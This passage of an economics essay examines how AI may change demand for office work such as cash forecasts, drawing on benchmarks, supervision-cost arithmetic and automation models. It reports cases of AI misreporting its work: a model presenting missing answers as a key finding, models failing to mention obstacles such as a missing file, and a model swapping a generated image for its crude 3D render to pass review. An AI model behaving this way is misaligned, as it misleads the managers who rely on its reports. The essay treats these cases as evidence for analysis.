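Something similar may be happening in American courts. The share of federal civil cases with a self-represented party, excluding prisoners' petitions, stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for almost two decades, but Zhang and colleagues found that it reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. They used prisoners' petitions in the same districts as a comparison, since prisoners presumably have less access to chatbots. Relative to those petitions, the share rose by 6.6 percentage points after 2022, or 5.7 after allowing for earlier trends. It rose most in several kinds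 of case where the litigant has to draft a complaint. In civil rights suits, for instance, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from an average of 26% to 38%.

Some people who now represent themselves would otherwise have given up their claims, so lawyers didn't lose all of that work. The number of cases in which everyone had a lawyer grew 21% between 2022 and 2025. But in 2025 it was still 3% lower than in 2019, while the number of self-represented cases was 62% higher.

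Freelance writers have a clearer reason to worry. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares what people do in ChatGPT with what clients hire freelancers to do on Upwork. Writing content such as blog posts and product descriptions made up about 14% of the ChatGPT conversations sampled, and Upwork postings for it fell at more than twice the rate of postings overall between early 2023 and early 2025. In 43 of 63 kinds of work, heavy ChatGPT use went with a shrinking share of postings, or light use with a growing one. The other 20 didn't fit this pattern, so clients doing the work themselves explains only part of the change in postings.

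The extra work can also go to another occupation. Accountants were the first professionals to use VisiCalc, but much of the merger modelling that followed went to people on Wall Street, and the number of financial managers and management analysts grew much faster than the number of accountants. AI may spread work even more widely. Chin and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that, among ChatGPT work messages about tasks belonging to a particular occupation, 43.5% come from people in a different one. This figure measures messages rather than hours, and some of these people may always have done a little of the work. But if sales managers now draft their own cash forecasts, the number of forecasts can grow without creating more work for analysts.

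However, companies have not obviously moved legal work to their own staff. Zhang and colleagues found that 29.0% of privately employed lawyers worked outside the legal industry in 2024, compared with 28.7% in 2019.

### Analysis that only keeps up with the other side

Dick York, a property investor in California, negotiated a lease that combined a monthly rent with a percentage of his profits. He used a spreadsheet to find a point at which agreeing to a higher rent would reduce the total he paid. Levy notes that the landlord had no spreadsheet. If the landlord had bought one, both men would have done more analysis and York would have lost his advantage. Mitch Kapor, who ran Lotus, knew of a venture capital firm that assumed entrepreneurs manipulated their spreadsheets and kept its own model to correct for this.

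Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that two sides in a legal matter can each produce more work without either client getting a better result. This is a good objection to claims about AI's benefits, but a weaker one to a forecast of jobs, because people who produce analysis to match a competitor's still get paid. Rivalry may even increase demand, since one side's purchase gives the other a reason to buy.

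I would still count on this demand less than on demand from a shop owner who has never had a forecast. Sensible parties won't spend more negotiating a lease than it is worth, and both sides would save money by agreeing to do less. A judge can also limit how much each side files.

### Finding an elasticity for an occupation today

The most comprehensive recent estimates come from an AI model's judgement rather than sales data. For *The AI jobs transition framework*, an OpenAI report, Richmond (2026) had a GPT model read descriptions of more than 900 occupations. For each one, the model estimated how much more of its output customers would want within two to three years if the price fell by 10%. Estimated demand was among the most responsive to price for software developers and graphic designers, and among the least for firefighters and home health aides. Richmond combined these estimates with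 other measures and concluded that 12% of jobs could grow because of AI.

Richmond calls the elasticities rough indicators and says they are no substitute for causal evidence. For teachers, the model's estimates ranged from 0.3 to 0.45, while a Wisconsin study that Richmond cites found 0.72. The results also depend heavily on which model supplies the elasticities. The blog post *Four AI Futures for Turkey's Workers* (2026) applied a similar method to Turkish jobs and varied only the model. The share of employment in the group that would grow with AI was 2.6% with GPT, 3.5% with Claude and 19.4% with Gemini. The response to a 10% price cut is also a poor guide to the response to a 65% cut, because demand can become less responsive as prices fall, as it did in the industries Bessen studied.

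Another method is to estimate elasticity from past prices. BCG's *AI Will Reshape More Jobs Than It Replaces* does this by comparing changes in an industry's prices with changes in its real output. This at least uses real purchases, but prices and output both rise in a boom, which can make customers look indifferent to price. A better estimate needs a price change caused by a change in sellers' costs. The price change also has to occur across the whole market, because a firm that cuts its prices alone takes customers from its rivals, which makes demand seem more elastic than it is for the occupation as a whole.

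Anthropic (2025) found that when a task cost 1% more to do with Claude, businesses used Claude for it about 0.29% less, other things being equal. This elasticity measures demand for AI itself, so it would be a mistake to use it to estimate how many forecasts businesses want.

For software, the best evidence concerns hiring. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) covers 5,414 companies that could buy GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, from 2023. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.) Companies tended to adopt Copilot when an existing contract came up for review. They had set their review dates before Copilot existed, so the researchers could compare companies with earlier and later reviews. After a year, adoption had cut technical hiring by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39, with no detectable change in the total number of technical staff.

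Any increase in these companies' demand for software once it became cheaper to write was too small in the first year to sustain hiring at the old rate. This counts against the confident version of the Jevons argument for programmers, but not decisively, because new products can take longer than a year to plan and smaller companies may have hired the programmers these companies didn't. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) treats how demand for software will respond in the long run as an open empirical question, which seems right.

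The evidence for law and accounting is weaker. The largest law firms raised their rates in 2025, so we can't infer from their flat hours what clients would do if prices fell. Demand grew faster at lower-priced firms, which suggests that clients respond to price when choosing between lawyers, but not that lower prices lead them to buy more legal work overall. In accounting, Chin and colleagues found that bookkeeping and accounting made up 3.8% of Upwork postings in the first half of 2026, down 0.16 percentage points from a year earlier. The share may have fallen because clients did more of their own bookkeeping or because other kinds of work grew faster.

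Without a reliable figure, a forecaster can ask whether customers would plausibly buy 2.86 times as many. It helps to find out what limits their purchases now. A company legally required to have one audit a year won't order a second just because audits have become cheaper. A shop owner who has never paid for a cash forecast might well buy one at $175, unless she makes it herself.

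## Deciding whether an AI system is a tool or does the whole task

An analyst who uses a spreadsheet still has to do the three hours of judgement in each cash forecast. An AI system might take over that judgement too, and whether it does depends more on how the business arranges the work around the system than on which product it buys.

### Five questions to ask about the work

A forecaster can describe that arrangement by asking who starts the work, who specifies the steps, who handles exceptions, who checks the result, and who is responsible if it is wrong. The table gives likely answers for the monthly cash forecast.

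| | Spreadsheet | AI assistant inside Excel | AI agent asked for a finished forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work? | The analyst | The analyst | A manager, or a monthly schedule |
| Who specifies the steps? | The analyst, formula by formula | The assistant proposes formulas, and the analyst accepts or changes them | The agent |
| Who handles exceptions? | The analyst | The analyst, sometimes after a warning from the assistant | The agent, except for those it refers to a person |
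| Who checks the result? | The analyst | The analyst | The manager, or nobody |
| Who answers for it? | The analyst | The analyst | The manager |

Suppose a customer who owes $10,000 has stopped answering emails. With a spreadsheet, the analyst has to notice this and lower a figure herself. An assistant inside Excel can write a formula that spreads the $10,000 over the next three months, but only after she asks. An agent with access to the company's email might notice the silence and lower the figure by itself. Or it might leave the $10,000 in the total, and a manager who sees only the total wouldn't know.

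The questions about exceptions and checking matter most. Payroll software can run automatically on the last Friday of the month, following steps that a programmer wrote years ago, but it is still a tool for the clerk who handles exceptions, such as an employee with two bank accounts. Software can't be held responsible for the result, because a business can't sue or dismiss a program, so if the analyst is no longer responsible for the forecast, another person or company has to be.

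AI companies are trying to automate part of the work of handling exceptions. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, the model fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. If nobody replies, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for a person on consequential decisions. People then handle only the exceptions that the model recognises as consequential. If it treats the silent customer's case as a routine gap, nobody will be told about it.

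This change matters because much of what people do in spreadsheets is handle exceptions. In *AI, tools and transformation*, Evans describes how companies buy dedicated software for work that many people do often and in the same way, while employees handle edge cases and one-off questions in Excel, email and shared folders. He sees the chatbot as another place for this improvised work. Accounting packages mostly left the exceptions to people, but an agent that does improvised work well could handle many of them.

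The same product can be a tool in one office and do the whole task in another. If an analyst asks an agent for a draft, corrects its assumptions and takes the result to the managers, the agent is a fast tool. If a manager asks the agent directly and acts on its answer, the agent has done the whole task. Giving everyone a chatbot isn't enough to get whole tasks done this way. Evans compares it to giving everyone a PC and Lotus 1-2-3 in 1983, which was not how companies made invoice processing efficient.

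### Why "routine" no longer marks the boundary

Autor, Levy and Murnane, who studied the cheque departments at Cabot Bank, proposed a simpler guide to which tasks people would keep. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules written by a programmer, and nonroutine if nobody understood the rules well enough to write them down. Repetitive work can therefore be nonroutine. Truck drivers do much the same thing every day, but the paper gave driving as an example of nonroutine work because nobody could write rules for everything that happens on a road.

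"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003) predicted that computers would replace people in routine tasks, such as calculation and record-keeping, and complement people who did nonroutine mental work, such as diagnosing illnesses or writing legal documents. American data from 1960 to 1998 supported this. Work shifted from routine tasks towards nonroutine mental ones, most of all in the industries that adopted computers fastest.

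The distinction fits a spreadsheet very well. The arithmetic and copying in the cash forecast, which take seven hours, follow rules. The analyst's guess about when each customer will pay doesn't follow a rule, or at least not one she could state, even if she usually guesses right.

A system that learns from examples doesn't need its user to state the rule. Given ten years of invoices and payment dates, a program can find which customers tend to pay late in December, even if nobody at the company had noticed. Language models learned from enormous amounts of text in a similar way, and they can draft a contract although nobody has written complete rules for drafting one. Legal writing was on the 2003 list of tasks that computers would help people do.

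It therefore matters less than it used to whether anyone can state the rule, and more whether there are plenty of examples and whether someone can easily tell a good result from a bad one. Programming, for example, is nonroutine by the 2003 definition, but developers can run a program to see whether it works, and coding is among the things AI does best.

The old boundary still partly describes where AI is weak. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in tests by the research group Epoch AI, the best models did well at defined tasks such as coding and data analysis but fell short on tasks that needed broader judgement, such as designing an informative experiment. But the next model could reduce this weakness, whereas a programmer in 1985 could not automate a task if nobody could write down its rules. The analyst's judgements are probably safest from automation when they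 are based on information that no AI system has, such as a customer's remark over lunch that he is thinking of closing his business.

### What AI does now on paid office work

AI researchers measure progress by scoring different systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Scores for office work in 2026 range from 12% to over 80%, largely because some benchmarks cover more of a job than others.

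GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, tests AI on parts of jobs. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a report or a spreadsheet, and supplied the files needed to do them. Other experts then compared the AI's result with a professional's without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The results it published for GPT-6 Astra six months later don't include GDPval.

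The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI can complete whole commissions. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, which together were worth more than $140,000 and took professionals over 6,000 hours, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The average project took about 25 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. Mazeika (2025) reported a best rate of 2.5%, or six projects, in *Remote Labor Index*. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic has released two newer versions of Fable since then, so the best rate is probably higher now.

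Many of the projects are very different from accounting. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted an animated advertisement for a tree surgeon. A low score on these is weak evidence about how well AI can do bookkeeping. The length of a project was a poor guide to whether AI could do it. AI systems finished in minutes some work that would take a person hours, including some coding and digital art, but failed at some work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music.

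Neither benchmark covers a whole profession. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores wouldn't imply end-to-end automation of a profession. For these tasks, someone has already started the work and written the brief, and those steps are a large part of the difficulty in many office jobs.

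*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test that came closer to real working conditions by using tasks from Epoch's own staff. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and researching data centres. Each model got about as much context as a new employee, a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt without human help. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result.

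One failure shows why the missing 35% matters. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, which would have misled a manager who read only the conclusion.

In November, Epoch tested six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. However, two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre.

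OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has a section headed "Professional outputs that match industry standards". That claim and Hong's result could both be true if Epoch is stricter than most employers. Epoch is one small research organisation that set its own standard, and a business that wants an adequate monthly forecast might accept work that Epoch would reject.

Results closer to finance and accounting are harder to interpret. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reported in *GDPx* a best score of 12% on a benchmark that includes finance and law, as of early November. They chose fields where advanced AI would be most valuable and set out to make the tasks hard, so the score is weak evidence about ordinary bookkeeping. By late November GPT-6.2 Astra led on the benchmark's 206 tasks, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6 Astra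 scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of the tests OpenAI lists under professional work, and its predecessor scored 18.1%.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of 50 simulated tax assignments, includes a case in which an AI agent answered correctly but left out an important warning. Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024, asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. The agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter a great deal if the sale fell through. An accountant might have been worth paying for that warning alone. Surge sells data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing what their models still get wrong.

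The broadest of these tests, ORGWorld, put 18 models through simulated nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities changed and the model had to follow the organisation's rules. *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the models completed fewer than 20%. A worker who failed as often as Fable 5.2, about three days in ten, wouldn't keep the job for long, but the gap between models suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal.

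| Benchmark | What the AI has to produce | Best result | How much of a job it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | One piece of work from a full brief | As good as a professional's or better in 83% of comparisons (March 2026) | A piece |
| Remote Labor Index | Everything a freelance client ordered | 15.8% of projects (July 2026) | A finished commission |
| Epoch's staff tasks | Work that Epoch's employees do regularly | 82% of criteria, but no task up to standard (November 2026) | Several finished tasks from different jobs |
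| ORGWorld | A day's changing duties | 69.6% of days (December 2026) | A simulated workday |

For most occupations, there are few benchmark results to consult. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to the government's job descriptions and found that they covered 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. In office and administrative support, 21 of 51 occupations had any real coverage. Mercor supplies experts to AI developers and would benefit from demand for more benchmarks, but a forecaster can easily check whether one exists for a particular occupation. If not, the best evidence will come from giving an AI agent last month's work and comparing its results with what the workers produced.

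In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan argued that no milestone an AI company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. The benchmarks give some support to this, since even if a system got a perfect score, an employer would still have to decide who should check the work and be responsible for it.

### What supervision costs

Suppose a task takes a person four hours. If she gives it to an AI agent instead, she spends 0.1 hours (six minutes) on instructions and half an hour reviewing the result. With probability p the result is usable and she is finished. Otherwise she throws it away and does the task herself. Her expected time is

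0.1 + 0.5 + (1 − p) × 4 = 0.6 + (1 − p) × 4 hours.

That is 2.2 hours if p is 0.6, and 1.0 hour if p is 0.9. She saves time whenever p is above 0.15. If an agent succeeded only as often as Fable 5 did on the Remote Labor Index, she would save about two minutes per task, though she could save more by giving it only the kinds of work it does well.

By Epoch's standard, p was close to zero, because no model did any task well enough. Epoch's 82% is the share of criteria met. It is not a good estimate of p, because a forecast that meets 82% of the criteria is still unusable if its opening balance is wrong.

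But an unusable result may still save time if the worker can repair it. If every result needs an hour of repairs, the task takes her 1.6 hours (0.6 + 1) instead of four, so an agent that never produces a finished result could still cut her hours by 60%. Under the five questions, the agent would count only as a tool, because she handles the exceptions and checks the result, but her employer would need far fewer hours from her unless customers ordered much more.

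As the agent improves, supervision becomes most of the worker's remaining work. At p = 0.9, instructions and review take 36 of her 60 minutes. Even a perfect agent would still leave her with 36 minutes of work if she reviewed everything, so the largest remaining saving comes from dropping the review.

Whether this makes sense depends on the cost of letting a bad result through. Call this cost L, measured in hours of the worker's pay. Without review, the expected cost of a task is 0.1 + (1 − p) × L. This is lower than the cost with review if

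L < 4 + 0.5 ÷ (1 − p).

The table converts the result to dollars at the analyst's $50 an hour and ignores the price of the AI.

| Chance that the result is usable | Expected human hours with review | Dropping review pays if a bad result costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.2 | $263 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | $450 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | $2,700 |
| 0.999 | 0.60 | $25,200 |

A bad cash forecast could leave a business unable to pay its staff, which would cost far more than $450. An agent that was right nine times in ten would therefore still need someone to check its forecasts. But if it only sorted receipts into categories, a mistake might cost $20 and the review would be a waste of money.

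The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every bad result, but people miss some. In an experiment by Raymond Panko, who studied spreadsheet errors at the University of Hawaii, students working alone found 63% of the errors planted in a spreadsheet, and groups of three found 83%. If a reviewer catches only 63% of bad results, the threshold at p = 0.9 rises from $450 to about $600, because a less effective review is worth less. A manager who glances at the total and approves it may add almost no value.

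The business also needs to know p, which requires someone to judge the results. An AI judge may pass work that people would reject. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human evaluators' scores for earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people passed 6.3%, so people would have rejected well over half of the projects it passed. In one of these, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its crude 3D model, and a judge would have to open the model to notice. Hong also found that models preferred their own work to better work by people.

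AI review can still help before a person sees the result. In the same project, a second AI agent criticised each deliverable and the first agent revised it, which improved the work. But a business that no longer wants to review every result should probably keep reviewing a random sample. If the business uses one system for thousands of forecasts, the same mistake can appear in all of them, and the average cost of a single error would understate the danger.

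Epoch has partly automated making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Charts are good candidates for automation because anyone who knows the data can check one in seconds. Much of the copying in a cash forecast is also easy to check, since a program can compare the opening balance with the bank's figure. But nobody can check an assumption about late payments this way until the customers have paid or failed to pay.

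### Spreadsheet errors and AI errors

People have depended on unreliable spreadsheets for decades. In a 2008 review, Panko combined several audits of spreadsheets in real use and found that 88% contained errors, though some of the errors were harmless. A fair comparison would therefore judge AI against offices where the figures are sometimes wrong.

Mistakes in a spreadsheet are usually made by a person. According to JP Morgan's own 2013 report, its risk model had a wrong formula and also relied on people copying and pasting figures between spreadsheets. An AI agent might have copied the figures more reliably and even flagged the formula. But an agent can also take a wrong step that nobody asked for, and may take a different one next month.

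A reviewer can find errors in a spreadsheet by inspecting its formulas. In 2013 a graduate student, Thomas Herndon, obtained the spreadsheet behind a famous paper on government debt by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, and found that an average left out five countries. Anyone who clicked on the cell could see which rows the formula covered. A reviewer can check an agent's forecast the same way if the agent delivers it as a workbook with ordinary formulas. If it delivers a finished document instead, she has to reconstruct the calculation, and her half-hour of review may turn into two hours.

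Omissions, such as Anna's missing deadline, are harder to spot in either case because there is no wrong cell to click on. In two of its tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in its coding product substantially reduced the problem. If the bank's file for November were missing and an agent used October's without reporting it, the cash forecast would look complete.

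Companies never fully settled who is responsible for a spreadsheet. Davies (2026), in *snobby about excel*, describes the long struggle between IT departments that want one secure source of data and employees who find it quicker to open Excel. In an introductory note, the economist Brad DeLong recalls the professionals' rule that people could tinker in Excel for their own use, but somebody had to rebuild, check and own anything that mattered. Davies points out that the damage from Excel is limited because a spreadsheet eventually gets so large that its owner gives up and calls the IT department. AI coding tools may remove that limit, and he wonders whether AI can fix the problems it creates at a reasonable cost.

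Investigators can often trace a spreadsheet mistake to the person who wrote the formula and the person who approved it. When an AI agent produces a forecast, the manager who asked for it may not know the assumptions behind it, and the software company will probably say that she should have checked. She is then held responsible for a mistake she had little control over, unless the business decides in advance who has to check what.

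### Does a legal signature protect a job?

Liability can hold a job's tasks together, but how many hours of work it preserves depends on what the law requires of the person who signs. Suppose 100 four-hour tasks a month each need an accountant's signature, however the work is done. Doing them all by hand takes 400 hours, or two and a half full-time jobs. If AI does the work with p = 0.9 and one accountant reviews every result, she needs 100 hours. If she only has to sign, at three minutes per task, she needs five hours.

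People who sign off on professional work are often legally required to do more than sign. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and got court decisions that didn't exist, and a colleague signed the document without checking them. In 2023 the judge fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000. Penalties like this give people a reason to keep reading what they sign. American auditors also have to supervise their staff and document the work behind their opinion. These rules require people to spend time on review, but they don't prevent AI from doing the work being reviewed.

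Even someone who is personally liable for work may do very little of it. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer certify accounts that many other people prepared. If software prepared the accounts, the two executives would still have to sign them, but that wouldn't save the preparers' jobs.

Responsibility can also move, at least partly, to a software company. Intuit, which makes QuickBooks, promises to pay the penalty and interest if its TurboTax program makes a calculation error on a customer's tax return. The customer still signs the return and answers for the facts in it. Together, the company and the customer answer for much of what an accountant used to, although neither would necessarily notice a deadline like Anna's.

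I therefore expect sign-off rules to protect a small number of senior reviewers much better than the people whose work they review. The analyst who prepares the monthly cash forecast has even less protection, because no law requires most businesses to produce a cash forecast. Her managers may want someone who can explain the forecast and take the blame if it is wrong, but they can change their minds at any time.

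## Working out what changes when no necessary task needs a person

Once software has cut an analyst's work on a cash forecast from ten hours to a six-minute check, removing the check is the step that matters most in economic models of automation, even though it saves only six more minutes. Better machines can make her work more valuable while a necessary task still needs her. When no necessary task does, those machines can substitute for any work she offers, and more demand for forecasts no longer helps her.

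### When task qualities multiply

In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production, one badly done task can ruin the whole product. The theory is named after the type of rubber seal whose failure led to the breakup of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply it to a worker whose employer automates some of her tasks. In their model, output is the quality of every task multiplied together, and the worker divides her time among the tasks that machines don't do.

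Suppose a worker splits her day equally between two tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day she gives it. Output is the product of the two qualities, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Her employer then gets a machine that does one of the tasks with a quality of 0.3. The machine is worse at that task than she was, but she can now spend the whole day on the other and do it with a quality of 1. Output rises to 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.

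Any machine with a quality above 0.25, half the worker's original quality, would have raised output. Imas sets out the general condition, and the threshold is even lower when the job has many tasks and the employer automates only one. In a job with ten equal tasks, the first machine needs only 39% of the worker's original quality. If machines take over nine of the ten, each needs 77%, because the gain from her extra time on the remaining task has to make up for the faults of nine machines.

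These results assume that workers always do better work when they have more time. An analyst who thinks of everything relevant in three hours won't choose better assumptions if she has ten, so giving the arithmetic to a bad machine would only make her forecast worse.

Higher output makes higher pay possible, but how much higher depends on whether a machine could also do the worker's last task. Suppose a unit of output sells for $1,000 and each machine costs $10 a day. Without machines, the worker produces $250 a day, so no employer could pay her more than that. The table shows how this limit changes as machines improve.

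| Quality of a machine | Most an employer would pay her if machines can do only one task | Most an employer would pay her if machines can do both |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | $250 | $250 |
| 0.3 | $290 | $220 |
| 0.5 | $490 | $260 |
| 0.8 | $790 | $170 |
| 0.95 | $940 | $58 |
| 1 | $990 | $10 |

In the last column, the employer compares her with a second machine. At a quality of 0.8, she and one machine produce $800 a day, while two machines produce $640 (0.8 × 0.8 × $1,000). Replacing her would lose $160 of output and add $10 in rent, so she is worth up to $170 a day to the employer. When the second machine is as good as she is, she is worth only the $10 it costs to rent.

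These are limits, and her actual pay also depends on how many other people can do the task and how many employers want them. But they show why Gans considers the effect on wages less predictable once full automation becomes credible. A better machine raises what the worker contributes, but it also makes replacing her a better option for the employer.

Employers also have more reason to automate the last task than any earlier one. Imas supposes that automating a task costs $10 million. If 19 other tasks still need a person, the employer has to keep paying the worker, but if this is the only task left, the employer saves her whole wage. He therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who have seven or eight tasks that depend on each other. One reader commented that, on this logic, white-collar workers would become increasingly valuable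 and then suddenly lose that value.

*O-Ring Automation* doesn't require the end to be that sudden, since a cautious employer might run the machine alongside the worker for a year. But the comment identifies a real problem for forecasters. If an analyst's pay has risen with each new version of her software, they can't tell from that alone which column of the table she belongs in.

### Growiec's two cases

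*O-Ring Automation* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, took Gans and Goldfarb's paper as a sign that the labour share (the part of the income from production that goes to workers) is unlikely to collapse. The paper supports that conclusion only as long as some necessary task needs people.

Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, works out what happens with and without such a task. His model has two levels. The first combines two tasks into a product, and the second combines people and machines within each task. Without the constants that set the units, the formulas are:

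T = [a·T₁^ε + (1 − a)·T₂^ε]^(1/ε), where ε is below 0

Tᵢ = [bᵢ·Mᵢ^θ + (1 − bᵢ)·Lᵢ^θ]^(1/θ), where θ is above 0 and at most 1

T is the amount of the product, and T₁ and T₂ are the amounts of the two tasks. Mᵢ and Lᵢ are the machine and human work in task i, and a and bᵢ are weights. Because ε is negative, a business can't make up for missing judgement with extra arithmetic. Because θ is positive, machines can replace people within a task, and when θ is 1 they do so perfectly. Partial automation means M₂ must be zero.

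As machines become more numerous or more productive under partial automation, the second task limits output, wages rise towards a ceiling, and the labour share tends to one. Under full automation, output keeps growing with the machines and the labour share tends to zero.

Suppose a product needs exactly one hour of each of two tasks, workers supply 100 hours, and machines supply 900. If one task needs people, the workers put all their hours into it and output is 100 units. The other task uses only 100 machine-hours. The owners of the remaining 800 undercut each other until a machine-hour costs nothing, so the workers earn all 100 units. If neither task needs people, the 1,000 hours make 500 units. Every hour is then worth half a unit, whether a person or a machine supplies it, so the workers earn 50.

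| Machine-hours | Output if one task needs people | Workers earn | Output if neither task does | Workers earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 (100%) | 50 | 50 (100%) |
| 50 | 75 | 50 (67%) | 75 | 50 (67%) |
| 900 | 100 | 100 (100%) | 500 | 50 (10%) |
| 1,900 | 100 | 100 (100%) | 1,000 | 50 (5%) |

With full automation, the workers in the last column earn the same as they did before there were any machines. If one task still needed them, they would earn twice as much.

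Nobody would build 800 machines to stand idle, so in practice the labour share would stop short of one. Growiec avoids this problem by taking the number of machines as given. In his model, if machines are relatively better at one of the two tasks, they take over that one first, and full automation happens in three phases. Labour's share falls while machines move into the first task, rises while people do only the second, and falls for good once machines are productive enough to do both. During the middle phase, the formulas are the same as for partial automation, so a forecaster can't tell from a steady or rising labour share whether the economy is in the partial or the full automation case.

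A labour share near zero doesn't require falling wages either. If people and machines are slightly imperfect substitutes, wages still grow, but more slowly than output. With θ at 0.8 and output growing 5% a year, wages would eventually grow 1% a year.

Growiec's claim that full automation causes unemployment is weaker than it sounds. In his example, one household receives everything the economy produces, including what the machines earn. It stops working partly because it is already rich. A household with the same preferences that lived only on wages would keep working the same hours however low the wage fell. So people who own no machines would more likely be badly paid than unemployed, unless there were a minimum wage.

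His real-world example compares Kodak, which employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, with Instagram, which fifteen people founded in 2010 and sold for over $1 billion in 2012. The example fits only loosely, because Instagram's users take their own pictures with phones that other companies make. Much of the work moved to customers and other industries, as happened when travellers began to book their own flights.

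### The cash forecast without a reviewer

Suppose AI makes the whole cash forecast for $5, and the analyst only reviews it, which takes 0.1 hours and costs another $5. The price falls from $500 to $10. If the elasticity of demand stayed at 1.5, customers would buy about 354 forecasts for each one they bought before, and the analyst's total hours would rise from 10 to about 35. If the managers then dropped the review, the price would fall to $5 and customers would buy 1,000 forecasts for each one they bought originally, but the analyst's hours would fall to zero.

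The figure of 35 hours isn't credible, because nobody can expect the elasticity to stay the same over a fifty-fold fall in price. If it did, a business that once ordered one forecast a month would order about 12 a day, and its monthly bill would rise from $500 to more than $3,500. A manager who spent five minutes reading each forecast would need almost 30 hours a month. New customers could take some of the extra forecasts, but hundreds would be needed for each existing customer.

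To keep her ten hours of work, the analyst needs 100 orders for each one she had before. If elasticity instead fell in proportion to the price, as in one of the demand curves Bessen considered, customers would buy only 4.3 forecasts for each one they bought before, and she would spend 26 minutes reviewing them. Her job would almost disappear even though a necessary task still needed a person.

Growiec's result for partial automation doesn't contradict this, because it describes a whole economy in which workers can move to whichever task is scarce. That task may be outside the occupation they started in.

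### Would people do the new tasks?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish three effects of automation on the demand for labour. The displacement effect is the work that machines take from people, such as the seven hours of arithmetic in the original forecast. The productivity effect is the extra demand that comes from cheaper production, including demand for the tasks people still do. The third effect, which Gans follows them in calling reinstatement, comes from new tasks that people do better than machines, such as answering the what-if questions that clients brought to accountants after VisiCalc.

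The productivity effect can be too small to make up for displacement, especially if the machine is barely cheaper than the worker. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that automation could benefit workers, but only if it vastly outperforms them. Similarly, in the table of machine-hours, 50 machine-hours raised output but not the workers' earnings, while 900 doubled those earnings if one task still needed people.

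Growiec points out that Acemoglu and Restrepo's analysis depends on assuming that some tasks will always need people and that people will be the first to do new tasks, at least for a while. If no task needs people, cheaper production only raises demand for machine work, and if machines can do new tasks from the start, those tasks create no jobs.

The second assumption used to be easy to defend because somebody had to understand a task before anyone could build or program a machine for it. But a general-purpose AI system might attempt a new task the day someone thinks of it.

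AI would at first have few examples of a new task to learn from, which gives people a head start. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models how machines catch up. In its economy, doing a task produces data that make machines better at it, so labour "trains its own replacement". An analyst who corrects an AI agent's assumptions every month produces the examples it lacks. Data from one task can also help machines with related tasks. If such links connect every task to every other, even indirectly, machines eventually do nearly everything in the model. New tasks could still keep people busy if they appeared faster than machines learned them, but the model has a fixed range of tasks, so it can't be used to predict whether they would.

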